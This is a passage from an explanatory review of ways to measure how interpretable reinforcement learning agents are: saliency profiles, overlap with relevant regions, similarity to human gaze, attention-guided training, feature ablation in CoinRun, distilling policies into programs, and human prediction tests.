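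Attention to an unrewarded object isn't necessarily a mistake. Beylier and colleagues consider attention to the worthless ball misplaced. However, both balls start in the middle and move in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so the worthless one may at first help the agent locate the other. That wouldn't explain why agents sometimes chase the worthless ball.

The main results were similar with three other saliency methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blurring. However, the exact shares of saliency changed. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did. In the Pong games, all three methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, whereas relevance propagation put most of it on the objects. Coverage would probably differ a lot between these methods,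 even though they identify the same ball as more important.

Because the profile adds up pixels, an object can get a high value just by being large. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the Pong ball, its share rose substantially even in untrained agents. The profile also can't represent relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. Since it is a list of numbers, it doesn't rank agents by interpretability. It can support a statement like "DQN relies on the bricks more than PPO does", which is more useful than a ranking to someone who plans to change the bricks.

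### Overlap with the relevant parts of the image

A single score is possible if someone decides in advance which parts of the image an agent should use. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, define two such scores for a simulated car that must stay in its lane, treating the right edge line and the dashed centre line as relevant and everything else as background.

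- The feature overlapping rate is the share of the relevant area that the agent's mask keeps.
- The background elimination rate is the share of the background that the mask removes.

Together these determine coverage. If the relevant features fill a share f of the frame, then

coverage = f × overlapping rate + (1 − f) × (1 − elimination rate).

Suppose f is 10%. A mask that keeps 90% of the relevant area and removes 90% of the background has a coverage of 9% + 9% = 18%. A mask that misses the relevant area completely and removes 80% of the background also has a coverage of 18%, so coverage can't distinguish the two masks, but the two rates can.

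Shi and colleagues made their masks by training a separate network to keep as little of the frame as possible without changing the agent's actions. By varying the penalty on the mask's size, they got several masks for the same agent. They then let the agent drive with only the masked frames as input, and calculated how much of the variation in its return (its total reward) each score explains, on four of their maps:

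| R² with return | Empty | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination rate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Overlapping rate | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Product of the two | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Lane markings presumably fill only a small part of the frame, so the elimination rate is nearly the same as mask sparsity. On its own, the elimination rate explains at most 9% of the variation, but R² measures only how well a straight line fits and would miss a pattern in which both very wide and very narrow masks are bad. The product does much better because a mask scores well only if it keeps the lines and removes the background.

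These correlations compare masks for one agent, so they don't show that agents with higher scores drive better. Shi and colleagues also compare agents trained with three algorithms, and the PPO agent did best on every map. The masks for the other two kept nearly all the lane markings but also a lot of background. That agrees with the Starpilot result, in which the better player had the narrower saliency maps, but three algorithms are too few to establish a trend.

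On nine of the ten maps, the agent earned more reward with masked frames than with full ones. If removing the background improves the driving, the background must have been affecting it, but the mask doesn't show this. The mask seems to highlight what is enough for good driving rather than everything the agent uses.

Finally, both rates depend on what the researchers consider relevant. An agent that steers by the edge of the grass would score badly even if this strategy worked well and was easy to explain.

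### Similarity to human gaze

Researchers can use recordings of where people look, instead of their own judgement, to determine what is relevant. Guo and colleagues did this in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020). According to Beylier and colleagues' summary, PPO agents' perturbation maps gradually became more similar to human gaze in Atari games, and this increase correlated with better play.

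Guo and colleagues measured similarity with correlation coefficients and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A common form of this divergence is Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the share of human gaze on each part of the screen and Q is the share of saliency. It is 0 when the two match. If people look only at the ball, a map with half its saliency on the ball scores ln 2, or 0.69, and a map with 1% there scores 4.6. The measure requires eye-tracking data for each game, preferably from several people, since players may look at different things.

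The correlation with performance makes the gaze score harder to use as a measure of interpretability, because a high score may just mean that the agent is good at the game. An agent can also attend to the ball exactly as a person would and still be hard to understand, because no one can work out why it moves the paddle as it does. The hint-copying agents' moves are easy to predict, yet these agents would have a low gaze score, because a person playing normally has no reason to look at the hint pixels. Gaze is also an imperfect record of what people use, since they can notice a moving enemy without looking straight at it.

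### What a score is worth after it becomes a training target

Researchers can train agents to have better-looking maps, which makes any score based on those maps harder to interpret. Hundal and colleagues do this with CAMAL, which adds the term λ(β − α) to the training loss, where α is the mean Grad-CAM saliency inside the relevant regions, β is the mean outside them, and λ sets the term's strength. Training therefore rewards the network for high saliency on the relevant regions and low saliency elsewhere.

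In the four Doom tasks, with five training runs per task, PPO agents trained this way produced maps that overlapped the relevant regions significantly better than ordinary PPO agents' maps did. Their average return was also higher, but not significantly. The better overlap shows that the training worked as intended, but it is less clear whether the agents now rely more on those regions. The network can reduce the extra loss by using the relevant objects more, or by changing its internal calculations so that Grad-CAM highlights them anyway.

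A made-up example shows how the second way could work. A network flattens its feature maps, and one 3×3 feature map responds only to the player's character, which always stays in the middle of the frame. The middle cell has an activation of 9 and the others are 0. If the next layer gives the middle cell a weight of 0 and the other eight a weight of 1, this feature map contributes nothing to the output. But Grad-CAM averages the weights to 8/9 and gives the middle cell a value of 8, so it highlights the character even though the output doesn't depend on it, while HiResCAM would give that cell a value of 0.

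Nothing suggests that CAMAL's agents learned this trick. The results for image classifiers are encouraging, since the area under the curve in Hundal and colleagues' insertion test was 35% larger for CAMAL than for a rival method that trains attention towards rougher reference regions. They didn't run this test on the agents, arguing that it is less meaningful there because an agent's output may depend on future states. That seems too cautious, because Huber and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Atari agents. Their results did, however, depend heavily on how they hid the pixels.

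The classifier results also show that overlap can change greatly with almost no change in accuracy. One network trained on photographs of pets had 74.0% overlap and 94.1% accuracy with CAMAL, and 4.8% overlap and 94.3% accuracy with the rival method.

A study shouldn't use overlap to compare an agent trained for overlap with one that wasn't. Coverage is unsuitable too, because the extra loss pushes the size of the highlighted area towards that of the relevant regions. To find out whether the training changed what the agent relies on, researchers need a measure that wasn't part of the training target, such as a test in which they remove something from the agent's input and measure how its behaviour changes.

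### Removing a feature from the network

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020), which rated the features of CoinRun agents, also reports such a test. One feature seemed to detect saws, and another seemed to detect enemies moving left. If the saw label was right, an agent without that feature should run into saws but otherwise play normally.

A feature in their analysis is a direction v in the space of a layer's channels. If a is the list of channel activations at one position, the part of it along v is (a·v / v·v) v, and the researchers edited the next layer's weights so that this part no longer had any effect. In practice, each feature lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was close to switching that channel off. They then ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

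| Levels failed because of | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Without the saw feature, the number of levels failed because of saws rose from 37 to 1,276, while no other kind of failure changed by more than 4 levels. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around.

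To check how complete the edit was, the researchers made the saws invisible to the original agent, which then failed because of saws in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature increased these failures by about 39% as much as making the saws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. A saliency map alone wouldn't have revealed that the label "saw detector" was correct but incomplete.

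This experiment involved one well-trained agent, but the same method could be used to compare agents. For each agent, researchers could name the features, write down which failures should increase when each one is removed, and count how many predictions come true. The score would measure whether people understand the agent's internal features, which coverage can't measure. The method takes a lot of work, requires access to the weights, and only works in games where the cause of a failure is easy to identify. It could also favour an agent with a few clear features and many unreadable ones, unless researchers report how much of the agent's behaviour the named features account for.

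Making objects invisible is simpler and works for any kind of network. It measures how much an agent's success depends on seeing the object, so researchers can run the same test on DQN and PPO agents without choosing a layer or an output. The frames also look fairly natural, since a level with invisible saws looks like one without saws. The main weakness is that the result depends on the agent's skill, because an agent that already runs into most saws can't get much worse when they are invisible.

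### The size of a program that imitates the agent

If an interpretable agent is one whose decisions a person could work through, a natural measure is the length of the instructions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, develop this idea in three steps:

1. Start with a trained neural network and train simpler policies, such as decision trees or linear formulas, to imitate it. In the method that generally worked better than plain copying, the imitator plays the game itself and the network supplies the right action for each state it reaches.
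2. Rewrite every policy as a plain program that does one operation at a time, with no hidden library functions.
3. Measure the program's size in bytes and the time it takes to choose an action.

The size stands in for how hard the whole policy is to read, and the time for how hard one decision is to work out. These can differ a lot. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but each decision uses only ten. One of the simpler programs drives a car up a hill using its position and velocity. It calculates three scores with six multiplications and picks the action with the highest score, which a person could do with a calculator.

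Without the rewriting, policies of the same type but very different sizes got almost the same scores. Kohler and colleagues report that, with the rewriting, their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which had found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. This agreement is some evidence of convergent validity, which coverage lacks. But it concerns broad types of model, and doesn't show that a person understands a 2-kilobyte tree better than a 3-kilobyte one.

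Applying the method to agents that play from images is harder. Kohler and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that lists the objects in each frame, because a tree that tests single pixels would be huge and unreadable. The program's size then depends on what the list contains. If the list includes the distance to the nearest saw, "jump when the saw is close" takes one test. Otherwise, the program has to calculate the distance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a similar method, INTERPRETER, whose trees can test combinations of features, and notes that both the combinations and the programming language are easy to change. This is convenient for users, but program sizes are therefore comparable only if every agent gets the same list and the same language.

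A small program is also informative only if it imitates the agent well. In the Atari games and in simulated robot tasks, even the best imitation method produced policies that on average fell well short of the original networks. A fair comparison could set a standard, such as choosing the agent's action in 95% of frames, and report the smallest program that meets it for each agent. That program would still describe the agent's behaviour and not its network, so it could match the agent on ordinary levels but not on unusual ones. An agent that runs to the right and jumps over obstacles would get a very good score, which is fair if the score is meant to measure only how simple its behaviour is.

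### How well people predict the agent's actions

All of these measures are proxies for human understanding. The most direct alternative is to ask people to predict what an agent will do next. Participants watch each agent play, with or without saliency maps, then see new frames and choose its next action. The measure needs enough participants, several agents per algorithm, and situations equally difficult for every agent.

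The raw percentage of correct predictions can mislead, because some agents repeat one action most of the time. Suppose agent A runs right in 85% of frames and agent B's most common action makes up 40%. If people predict A correctly 90% of the time and B 70% of the time, A is more predictable. But anyone could have reached 85% for A by always answering "right". One way to correct for this is

(accuracy − share of the most common action) / (1 − share of the most common action),

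which gives 0.33 for A and 0.5 for B. By this measure, people learned more about when B does what. Both numbers are worth reporting, since someone who has to work beside the agent cares about the raw percentage, while someone testing whether people understand its decisions needs the corrected one.

PPO agents sometimes take an unlikely action, so it's fairer to ask participants for the agent's most probable action than for the one it took. Several actions can also have the same effect, as in one version of CoinRun, where three of the nine actions do nothing. A participant who picks the wrong one of the three would be marked wrong without having misunderstood the agent.

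People can still predict an agent correctly for the wrong reason, as with the agent that runs right and ignores the coin. The test should therefore include changed levels, such as one where the coin starts behind the character. People who think the agent is going for the coin will wrongly predict that it turns around.
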